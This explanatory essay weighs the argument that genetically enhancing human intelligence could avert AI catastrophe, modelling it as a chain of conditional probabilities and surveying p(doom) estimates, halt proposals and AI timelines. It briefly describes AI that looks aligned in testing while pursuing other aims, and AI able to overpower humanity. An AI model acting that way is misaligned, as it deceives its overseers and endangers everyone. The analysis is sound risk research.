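# Probability chains in the argument that human enhancement will avert AI catastrophe

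## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humanity should make people much more intelligent, mainly by genetic means, because smarter people could prevent an AI catastrophe. Here, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Enhancement means any biological method that makes people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The best-known people who hold this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its most active advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who worked at the same institute for seven years. In 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that advocates editing the genes of human embryos.

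The argument holds only if its claims about AI, genetics and politics are all true. Each claim may be plausible on its own even if the combination is unlikely, so the argument's strength depends on how likely they are to be true together.

### What the smarter people would be for

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose aims match what people want of them. Developers train a system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims line by line, and behaviour that looks right in testing is compatible with many different aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the fear that a sufficiently advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The ability to overpower humanity makes this different from an ordinary engineering fault, because people can switch off a weak system that has gone wrong and try again, but not one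 that can defeat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the problem is insoluble. On their book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that people are nowhere near a solution and, at their present ability, cannot reliably tell whether they have one. They compare this to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from only believing that one knows, yet alchemists fooled themselves for centuries. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them. If the first serious failure kills everyone, researchers have to be right beforehand, as Einstein was when he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do this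 dependably, because they would notice when they were rationalising and would expect an idea to work only when it did.

So what they hope to get from enhancement is mostly better judgement, which is not quite what an IQ test measures.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against giving the alignment problem to AI instead of enhanced humans. They argue that an AI able to solve what defeats the best researchers would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They describe humans as coming "pre-aligned" because enhanced humans would share the brain architecture, emotions and basic motives of everyone else. The case for enhancement depends on this objection to using AI, since anyone who thinks AI systems can safely do much of the alignment work will see far less need for enhanced humans.

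They also say that an enforced halt to AI development has to come first, and that the enhanced researchers would have to be numerous and have years or decades to work. They currently find enhancement the most promising of several options, but say that whether it would succeed "remains very uncertain".

Benson-Tilsen has put the case more strongly. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he calls creating much more capable people the only way forward for humanity. He is milder elsewhere, calling it "one of our best hopes" in a 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, and "one of the few real hopes for humanity's survival" in his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for genetics to matter. The wording affects the arithmetic because humanity is lost without enhancement if it is the only way, but if it is one of a few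 hopes, humanity would have survived anyway in some of the scenarios where enhancement succeeds.

He also sees more ways for the smarter people to help. He borrows the card-player's word "out", meaning a card that could still win a losing hand, and argues that a halt gives people time but is wasted unless somebody uses that time to work towards an out. Enhanced people might solve alignment, find ways to keep a ban on dangerous AI in force, or deliver the cures and prosperity that people now want from AI, which would weaken the motive to build it. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post on a discussion forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), he adds that he does not know which contribution would matter more, because he has grown pessimistic about alignment. His version of the argument could therefore still hold if alignment proved too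 hard even for enhanced researchers, a finding that would badly damage Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

These verdicts are not independent, because the first reason Benson-Tilsen gave for his in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, his term for enhancement) was that Yudkowsky says so. The two are former colleagues and Benson-Tilsen defers to Yudkowsky, so their agreement should persuade an outsider less than agreement between strangers would.

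The argument has spread beyond this circle. Mother Jones (2026) traced it to a widely read 2023 essay by Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, co-founders of Bootstrap Bio, a company that has since closed for lack of money. They wrote that everyone's life depends on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" can learn to control the machines.

### How much smarter, and by what means

IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a very gifted one. Benson-Tilsen's stated goal is higher. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, which is more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. That would be an IQ of 205, though a score that extreme may not be meaningful.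 He calculates that strong genetic selection, using existing data on genes and intelligence, could add about 50 points, raising a child who would otherwise have scored 100 to 150. Unusually able parents, better genetic data or luck would have to supply the rest. Any estimate of whether enhanced people could solve alignment therefore has to specify which level of enhancement it assumes.

Four families of method come up in the debate. Clinics already sell embryo selection; the others are still in the laboratory or on paper.

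Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, which is the sum of the small statistical effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of cells that will become eggs or sperm. The change reaches the child's own eggs or sperm too, so later generations can inherit it.

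In vitro gametogenesis, which means growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, would let a laboratory turn a person's skin or blood cells into thousands of eggs. Parents could then choose among far more embryos, and biologists could edit the stem cells before making an embryo from them.

Adult methods would raise the intelligence of people who are already adults, without the wait for a child to grow up and become a researcher. Benson-Tilsen's survey covers gene editing in adult brain cells, signalling molecules that might restore childlike learning, transplanted neurons, and implants that would electronically link parts of one brain or link two brains.

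Benson-Tilsen calls the technologies that act on a future child's genes "reprogenetics". He avoids the word "enhancement" because it seems to him to presume agreement on what makes people better. As defined above, the word doesn't imply that a gain in intelligence is good for the person or for anyone else.

### Conditional probability and expected value

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(X|Y). Take a commuter who has to change trains. Her first train runs on time on 80 days in 100. When it does, she catches the second train 95 times in 100; when it is late, only 25 times in 100. The probability that the first train is punctual *and* she makes the connection is

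0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

She also sometimes makes the connection when her train is late, so her overall chance of making it is 0.76 + (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.81. Multiplying the two overall figures, 0.80 and 0.81, would give 0.65 for the chance that the train is punctual and she makes the connection, instead of the correct 0.76. She is much more likely to make the connection when the train is punctual, so the calculation has to use the probability of the second event given that the first has happened.

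She calculates expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Suppose a missed connection costs her $60 for a taxi. She misses it on 19 days in 100, so the expected cost is $11.40 a day. If leaving earlier would cut that to 4 days in 100, the expected cost would fall to $2.40, and leaving earlier would be worth $9 a day to her, minus the value of the sleep she loses. The $9 is the *change* in probability, 15 percentage points, multiplied by $60. Even if she were very likely to miss the train, she would have no reason to get up early if doing so barely changed that probability.

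Benson-Tilsen also multiplies probabilities when he ranks adult methods below genetic ones. Nobody yet knows which intervention would make an adult brain much more capable, so the chance of success is the chance that a workable one exists times the chance of carrying it out. He writes in the *FAQ* that this probability is "multiplicatively diminished". If each chance were one half, the product would be one quarter. He thinks the biology of the genetic route is much clearer, but that route also has uncertain steps whose probabilities multiply.

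### Why the size of the number matters

About eight billion people are alive. An action that lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation. A reduction of one in a million saves 8,000, and a reduction of one in a billion saves eight. The number of lives at stake is the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself show whether the action is worthwhile. Some writers also count future generations, and conclude that even a slight cut in the risk matters more than work on poverty or global health. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that conclusion in a paper that Riley Harris summarised.

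In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that reaching an out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk by "like a percentage point or something", even for someone who expects powerful AI fairly soon. That would be an enormous achievement. But he is estimating the effect of a whole field moving a decade faster, not of one donor's cheque or one couple's child, and he assumes that the out works once it arrives. If there were only a one in ten chance that enhanced people would make the world safe, the reduction would be a tenth of a percentage point. Enhancement might also make a catastrophe more likely, in ways that Benson-Tilsen himself lists in *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

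The number also has a more immediate importance because people use the argument to support a technology that many others want to stop. Mother Jones reports that Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China all prohibit embryo editing for reproduction, because the changes pass to descendants and nobody can predict their consequences. Bioethicists told NPR in 2025 that the renewed interest in gene-edited babies amounts to modern eugenics, and the Stanford scholar Hank Greely warned that when technologists who like to break things turn to reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies". Research and investment continue despite these objections. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Investors including OpenAI's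 chief executive, Sam Altman, have put $30 million into Preventive, an embryo-editing company whose stated goal is to prevent disease.

In that dispute, the claim that everyone may die without smarter people is a claim of urgency. Urgency can justify risks that people would ordinarily refuse, as when a doctor tries an unproven drug on a dying patient, but only to the extent that the action is likely to help. The case for a particular step, such as funding a laboratory or lifting a ban, therefore depends on how far it would lower the risk of AI catastrophe. A high probability of catastrophe is not enough to establish this, just as the commuter's 19 per cent was not enough reason for her to get up early.

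A very small probability that enhancement will avert AI catastrophe would remove the justification for hurrying, but it would not show that parents should be without these tools. Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics is worth having for the diseases it could prevent, even if AI posed no danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think modest enhancement is good in itself. Those arguments have to be judged separately.

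### The motivational firewall

Benson-Tilsen puts a limit on the argument. A commenter on *New cause area* pointed out that removing lead from people's surroundings can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that any better method exists. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the lead work but still wanted advanced biotechnology, mainly because he thinks humanity needs more exceptionally able people. He then added that "there has to be a motivational firewall here". The firewall separates his background motive of reducing the danger from AI from the concrete aims he asks society to share, which are to give parents safe and affordable tools and leave the choices to them. He means to be open about both, but in his view a supposed benefit to humanity must never become a reason to press anyone into having a child, or a particular kind of child.

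His reasons come from history. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* he recounts how governments in the first half of the twentieth century forced or pressured hundreds of thousands of people into sterilisation, and observes that coercion tends to look justified when a large benefit to all of society is weighed against one person's autonomy. The survival of the species is about as large a benefit as anyone could claim, so the AI argument is especially open to this abuse. His proposed safeguard, *The principle of genomic liberty*, would give parents rather than the state the right to choose their children's genomes, with possible exceptions for choices that are clearly very unsafe, remove a core aspect of human nature or do extreme harm to others.

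It is unclear whether the firewall would hold. One critic on the forum told him that he is not in charge of society and would have little say over the technology once it existed. He answered that this is why he wants laws, professional norms and a public ethic worked out in advance. When Mother Jones asked what would stop billionaire investors from taking over even a well-meaning company's technology, he conceded that he had no great answer.

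The firewall also lowers the probability estimate. If nobody may press couples to have enhanced children, or press those children to study AI, then the supply of enhanced researchers depends on the free choices of thousands of families and, later, of their children. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, writing that the children "can and should do what they want". An estimate consistent with the firewall has to use the probability of those free choices, which may be much lower than the probability that a directed programme would produce the intended researchers.

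## Writing the argument as a chain of probabilities

Those free choices are one of several conditions that must all hold. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the chance that everything goes to plan, but anyone making the estimate first has to decide what it should measure. As with the commuter's trains, a decision depends on how much an action changes the probability of the outcome, here an AI catastrophe. This change, written Δ, is the probability of catastrophe without the action minus the probability with it. Much of the public argument is about the probability of catastrophe itself, which people in the field call "p(doom)".

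### The stranger in the alley

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) uses a story to separate the probability of a bad outcome from the probability of preventing it in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. The story is a variant of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying for. In Thornley's version, God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in "a bajillion" that he is telling the truth, but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. The passer-by objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one,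 because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a probability of 50 per cent.

The passer-by should keep the wallet. Handing it over matters only if the coin would have landed tails and the stranger really can turn it, so the chance that it makes a difference is one half times one in a bajillion. Even if tails were certain, that chance would only double, and it would still be almost zero.

Thornley uses the story to criticize people who defend AI safety work on the grounds that p(doom) is high. He also rejects the opposite view, that such work is a mugging. He thinks one person has a respectable chance of averting catastrophe, since anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is less convincing than the story, because each acquaintance has to pass the case on and the last one has to act on it. The line of acquaintances is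 therefore also a chain, and the product of its probabilities can be small even when the line is short.

A commenter objected that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society or the United States government should do, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk. The reply agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for governments. For one person worried about being mugged into a career in AI safety, the corresponding assumption is that a high p(doom) means a high chance of personally averting doom, which is too doubtful to leave unstated.

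Another commenter pointed out that tiny contributions add up. If a huge number of people could each shift the coin slightly by giving up a wallet, and all refused because one wallet hardly mattered, everyone would go to hell to save some wallets. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion: when people want to make a difference themselves, as distinct from wanting the world to go better, and are also averse to risk, their separate choices can add up to a result that is worse for everyone. A small Δ is therefore no reason to refuse if the cost is equally small.

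A third commenter noted that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. Many people in AI safety believe that some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. The probability chain for enhancement therefore needs a term for harm, which the offer from the stranger in the alley didn't need because he could at worst do nothing.

### From four kinds of future to a formula

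Suppose a government is deciding whether to run a large enhancement programme. Every possible future falls into one of four boxes:

| | No catastrophe with the programme | Catastrophe with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe without it** | Averted | Unavoidable |
| **No catastrophe without it** | Safe either way | Backfire |

The probability of catastrophe without the programme is the sum of the top row, averted plus unavoidable. The probability with the programme is the sum of the right-hand column, unavoidable plus backfire. Subtracting the second from the first removes the unavoidable catastrophes, which leaves

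Δ = P(averted) − P(backfire).

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, derive the same identity for medicines, where a drug's average effect on survival equals the probability that it saves a patient minus the probability that it kills one. They imagine a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die whether or not they are given the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save one patient in ten and kill another one in ten. The average effect is zero in both cases, but a patient would want to know which was true. A Δ near zero for enhancement could likewise mean that the programme is harmless and useless, or powerful and dangerous. Mueller and Pearl can sometimes tell the two possibilities apart by adding a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Nobody can do that for the programme, because there is only one history to observe.

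To break "averted" into conditions that someone could estimate, let

- C be a catastrophe if nobody runs the programme,
- E be enhancement working in time, meaning before that catastrophe,
- A be the programme averting the catastrophe as a result, and
- B be backfire, in which enhancement causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

The formula is then

Δ = P(C)·P(E|C)·P(A|C,E) − P(not C)·P(B|not C).

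P(E|C) is the chance that enhancement works in time in the futures where catastrophe would otherwise strike. Powerful AI probably arrives earlier in those futures, which leaves less time for enhanced children to grow up, so P(E|C) is likely to be lower than the chance of timely enhancement across all futures. P(A|C,E) is conditional on both C and E, so it applies to futures where the enhanced people exist but nobody else's efforts would have been enough, perhaps because alignment turned out to be very hard. Estimating it by imagining a team of geniuses in an average future will give too high a value.

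Backfire can happen only where humanity would otherwise have been safe, so its probability is conditional on "not C". The central worry, which Benson-Tilsen takes up in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that more very clever people would mean more people building dangerous AI. If these people only hastened a catastrophe that was coming anyway, the world would lose some years of life, but Δ would stay the same because it measures only whether a catastrophe happens.

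The first term cannot exceed P(C), and the second cannot exceed P(not C). If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, Δ is positive only when the programme is more than nine times as likely to avert a catastrophe that would otherwise happen as to cause one that otherwise would not. If the chance is 90 per cent, Δ is positive when the programme is more than a ninth as likely. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore worry much less about backfire than someone who expects AI to turn out well.

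Some decision rules give harm more weight than benefit. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) describes a dispute over whether doctors should treat a patient only when the probability of benefit is, say, more than three times the probability of harm. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, and object that the stricter rule takes withholding treatment as the default.

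Watson and Beckers also identify a problem with the stricter rule. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a useless drug can appear to help some patients and harm others, because their luck might have been different without it. If patients have an even chance of recovery, Watson and Beckers's formula gives a useless drug a 25 per cent probability of harm and the same probability of benefit. The two cancel in Δ, but the three-to-one rule would reject the drug as dangerous. An estimate of B should therefore include only the catastrophes that enhancement causes, not those that occur because chance turned out differently.

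In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible plan for enhancement might be enough to weaken the motive to build dangerous AI, even before any enhanced child had grown up, though he presumes the effect would not be very large. The formula also omits this route, and including it would add a term for catastrophes averted without E.

### Who is deciding, and what happens otherwise

C is a catastrophe that happens if the decision-maker does not act, so its meaning changes with the decision-maker. A government choosing whether to create a programme compares it with a world without one, while a donor compares her gift with a world where other donors still give and laboratories carry on. If her gift raises the chance that the programme goes ahead by one in a thousand, her Δ is a thousandth of the programme's. A couple deciding whether to have an enhanced child has to estimate how much one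 more such child would add to the effect of all the others.

Benson-Tilsen appeals to this difference when he asks in the *FAQ* whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up enhancement. An early recruit to one field probably accounts for a larger share of its Δ than a late recruit to another field does, but may still contribute less if the first field's Δ is much smaller.

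The next choice is the baseline, meaning what would happen without any special effort. Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement would still make some progress. In the *FAQ* he notes that statistical genetics, reproductive science and stem-cell biology are all advancing for other reasons, and that the technology for lowering a child's risk of disease is almost identical to the technology for raising intelligence. Parents who want healthy children will therefore pay for much of the work. He offers this as evidence that the genetic route is feasible, which raises P(E|C). But it also reduces how much a new programme would add, because the baseline includes whatever parents and ordinary science would produce without it.

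Comparing the programme with doing nothing also leaves out other uses of the money. A commenter on *New cause area* thought working directly on AI alignment was more tractable. To answer him, we would have to estimate a second Δ, for the same sum spent on alignment, and compare the two.

### Creating enhancement or bringing it forward

If strong enhancement would come eventually without the programme, the programme only makes it come sooner. C then has to mean a catastrophe that happens even though enhancement would have arrived later. The programme can avert only catastrophes that would happen after enhanced people could make the world safe if the programme went ahead, but before they could do so without it.

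Benson-Tilsen works out the size of this effect in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. For a plan that would prevent catastrophe once complete, finishing *n* years earlier is worth roughly

Δ ≈ *f* × *n*,

where *f* is the yearly probability of catastrophe around the time of those *n* years. Nobody knows how long the plan would take, so the full calculation goes through each possible duration *t*. It multiplies the probability that the plan takes *t* years by the probability that catastrophe falls between the early finish and the late one, and adds up the results.

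In his more realistic example, the plan is to amplify human intelligence and then solve alignment. There is no chance of a solution for the first 20 years after the amplification method exists. The amplified people then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so the whole plan takes about 40 years. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent a year for as long as the world survives. Under those assumptions, starting in five years instead of ten lowers the overall risk by 2.3 percentage points, and starting in ten years instead of twenty lowers it by 3.2.

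The value of starting the plan in five years depends heavily on the baseline. Under the same assumptions, it would be worth about 10 percentage points if nobody would otherwise ever have started the plan, more than four times the value of bringing it forward from year ten. An advocate who quotes the larger figure is assuming that nobody else would ever have done the work.

All these figures overestimate Δ. Benson-Tilsen assumes that catastrophe is certain unless the plan succeeds, and that the amplified people will solve alignment if they have enough time. He says the results need to be scaled down for the chance that either assumption is wrong. He also assumes that the date of the catastrophe is independent of the plan's progress, which would be false if, for example, enhanced people sped up AI research.

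### The missing link: a halt

Summaries of the argument often omit Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that AI development must halt first. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They argue that even if AI-assisted medicine produced people well beyond Einstein's level, those people probably could not solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence fast enough to win an arms race.

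Let H be a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, lasting years or decades. The chance that enhancement works in time then splits in two:

P(E|C) = P(H|C)·P(E|C,H) + P(not H|C)·P(E|C,not H).

Splitting E is not enough, because Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the arms race concerns A. Enhanced people might exist in time and still fail for lack of years to work in. The product P(E|C)·P(A|C,E) in the formula for Δ therefore becomes

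P(H|C)·P(E|C,H)·P(A|C,E,H) + P(not H|C)·P(E|C,not H)·P(A|C,E,not H).

Yudkowsky and Soares put the second half of this sum close to zero, so for them the argument for enhancement depends on the halt. Benson-Tilsen puts it higher. He agrees that genetic methods are almost useless if AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. If AI is slow to arrive, enhanced people could grow up in time, even without a halt. In the *FAQ* he adds that, if humanity has one long-term way out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer.

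It makes sense to ask for the probability of a halt *given* a catastrophe because a halt can end. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can't, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI, or some rogue group would get round the ban. C includes catastrophes that come after a halt has failed. If a halt lasted forever, C would be false and enhancement would have nothing to avert. The relevant futures are those in which a halt lasts long enough for children to grow up and do their research, but there is still a catastrophe to avert when it ends.

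Since a halt makes catastrophe less likely, P(H|C) is lower than the overall probability of a halt. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent with a halt and 50 per cent without one. The chance of a halt followed by catastrophe is then 5 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe without a halt is 40 per cent, so P(H|C) is 5/45, or about 11 per cent. The lives that a halt saves on its own are part of the baseline, so they don't count as a benefit of enhancement.

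*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal for a halt. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest AI training runs, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to last "potentially decades", the timescale that enhancement needs. But the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, says that signatories would review the agreement every three years and that any of them could leave on 12 months' notice. The others could use those months to strip the departing country of the means to build superintelligence, if they were able to.

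*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives a reason to expect a shorter halt. In Gan's economic model of two rival powers, computing capacity keeps growing while both sides pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that cheats needs to catch up with the frozen frontier. At the start of the pause, the weaker power would need 12 months. Two years later it would need less than six, which leaves its rival little time to respond. In his main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides only until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would put chip production under supervision, which might slow the growth that drives his result. But he also discusses Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the pause runs from 2035 to 2040, so a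 child born when it began would be only five when it ended.

For now a halt is only a proposal. In September 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on American legislation that would ban superintelligence permanently, and two months later *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) described mounting pressure for a halt. An American law would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

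## Estimating the chance and the date of an AI catastrophe

The first factor in the formula, P(C), is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody runs the enhancement programme. People who publish a p(doom) rarely have such a programme in mind, so their figures can stand in for P(C). Before using one, we have to check what the forecaster counts as a catastrophe, the date by which it has to happen, and whether the figure assumes that people do nothing to prevent it.

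### What a published figure measures

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. P(C) also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it has no deadline, so Hubinger's own P(C) should be higher than the figure he gave.

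A forecast's date can easily get lost when others report it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post exactly but then describes it as a forecast for 2030, which shortens his decade to about four years. Shendruk mainly objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that the probability can't be calculated by counting past AI catastrophes. A p(doom) is a degree of belief, and as Axios notes, 10 per cent can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This uncertainty is a good reason to use a wide range for P(C), but a government deciding whether to pay for enhancement still needs some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

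*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For the question that best matches this definition of catastrophe, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline and no instruction to assume that nobody would respond to the risk. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

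Small changes in the question or the audience can change the answer considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent when organisers put a version of the question to an audience at Harvard. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, but nobody can say how much of the difference came from the wording, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk and more than two years of rapid progress had passed.

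*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the original question. These models learned from human writing, including much argument about p(doom), so their 10 per cent estimate adds little to the human answers.

The assumption about whether people respond can matter even more. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That is how Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his position. Christiano was arguing for a pause, and his figure describes what he expects without one. To get P(C) from it, we also need the chance that people slow down and the risk that remains if they do:

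P(C) = P(press ahead)·P(C|press ahead) + P(slow down)·P(C|slow down).

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination, with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This is a possible value for the last term. If pressing ahead and slowing down are equally likely, combining Christiano's 50 per cent with Greenblatt's 7 per cent gives a risk of about 29 per cent. If the chance of pressing ahead is 80 per cent, the combined risk is about 41 per cent. Neither man has endorsed this calculation, but it shows why Christiano's 50 per cent should not be put directly into the formula.

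Some people are already responding. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists reports from around the end of November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving specifics. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These steps fall far short of a halt, but they make it harder to use a forecast that assumes no response at all without adjusting it.

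### How far apart the estimates are

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The lower estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer reports that he found current models better aligned than he had expected, and that he was optimistic about using weaker but trustworthy AI to help people supervise stronger AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models they study are not really superhuman yet. Dalrymple's figure covers only extinction, so his P(C) could be much higher.

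The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in October, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), that there is about a 50 per cent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Axios collected estimates from several well-known figures that fall between his and Dalrymple's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that people could recover from.

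Trained forecasters have tended to give lower numbers, but they disagree even more. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

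In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. A forecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress could still be right that AI will not kill everyone, but anyone whose low estimate of that risk relied on AI staying weak for decades should have raised it by now.

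### When very capable AI arrives

P(E|C) depends on when the catastrophe comes, but forecasters mostly publish dates for other events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean by a "timeline", from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of the last human. The relevant event for enhancement is the one he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Enhanced researchers who finish their training after that date are too late to avert the catastrophe, even if everyone is still alive.

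The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, then the member of the group who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, saw only an even chance of it before 2029. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

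A report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, changed their minds most. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that, since October 2025, scores on a combined set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would now be progressing roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would without that contribution. In the previous forecasts, even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

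The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Lifland and colleagues use several methods and get similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are misleading, those methods will all give wrong dates.

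Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, but not as far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

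The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it surpasses any human expert, before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two men did not regard their probabilities as hugely different. The difference may indeed be small for someone deciding how to prepare for next year, but the gap between 2028 and 2040 is large for a programme that has to wait for children to grow up.

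### The case against confident short forecasts

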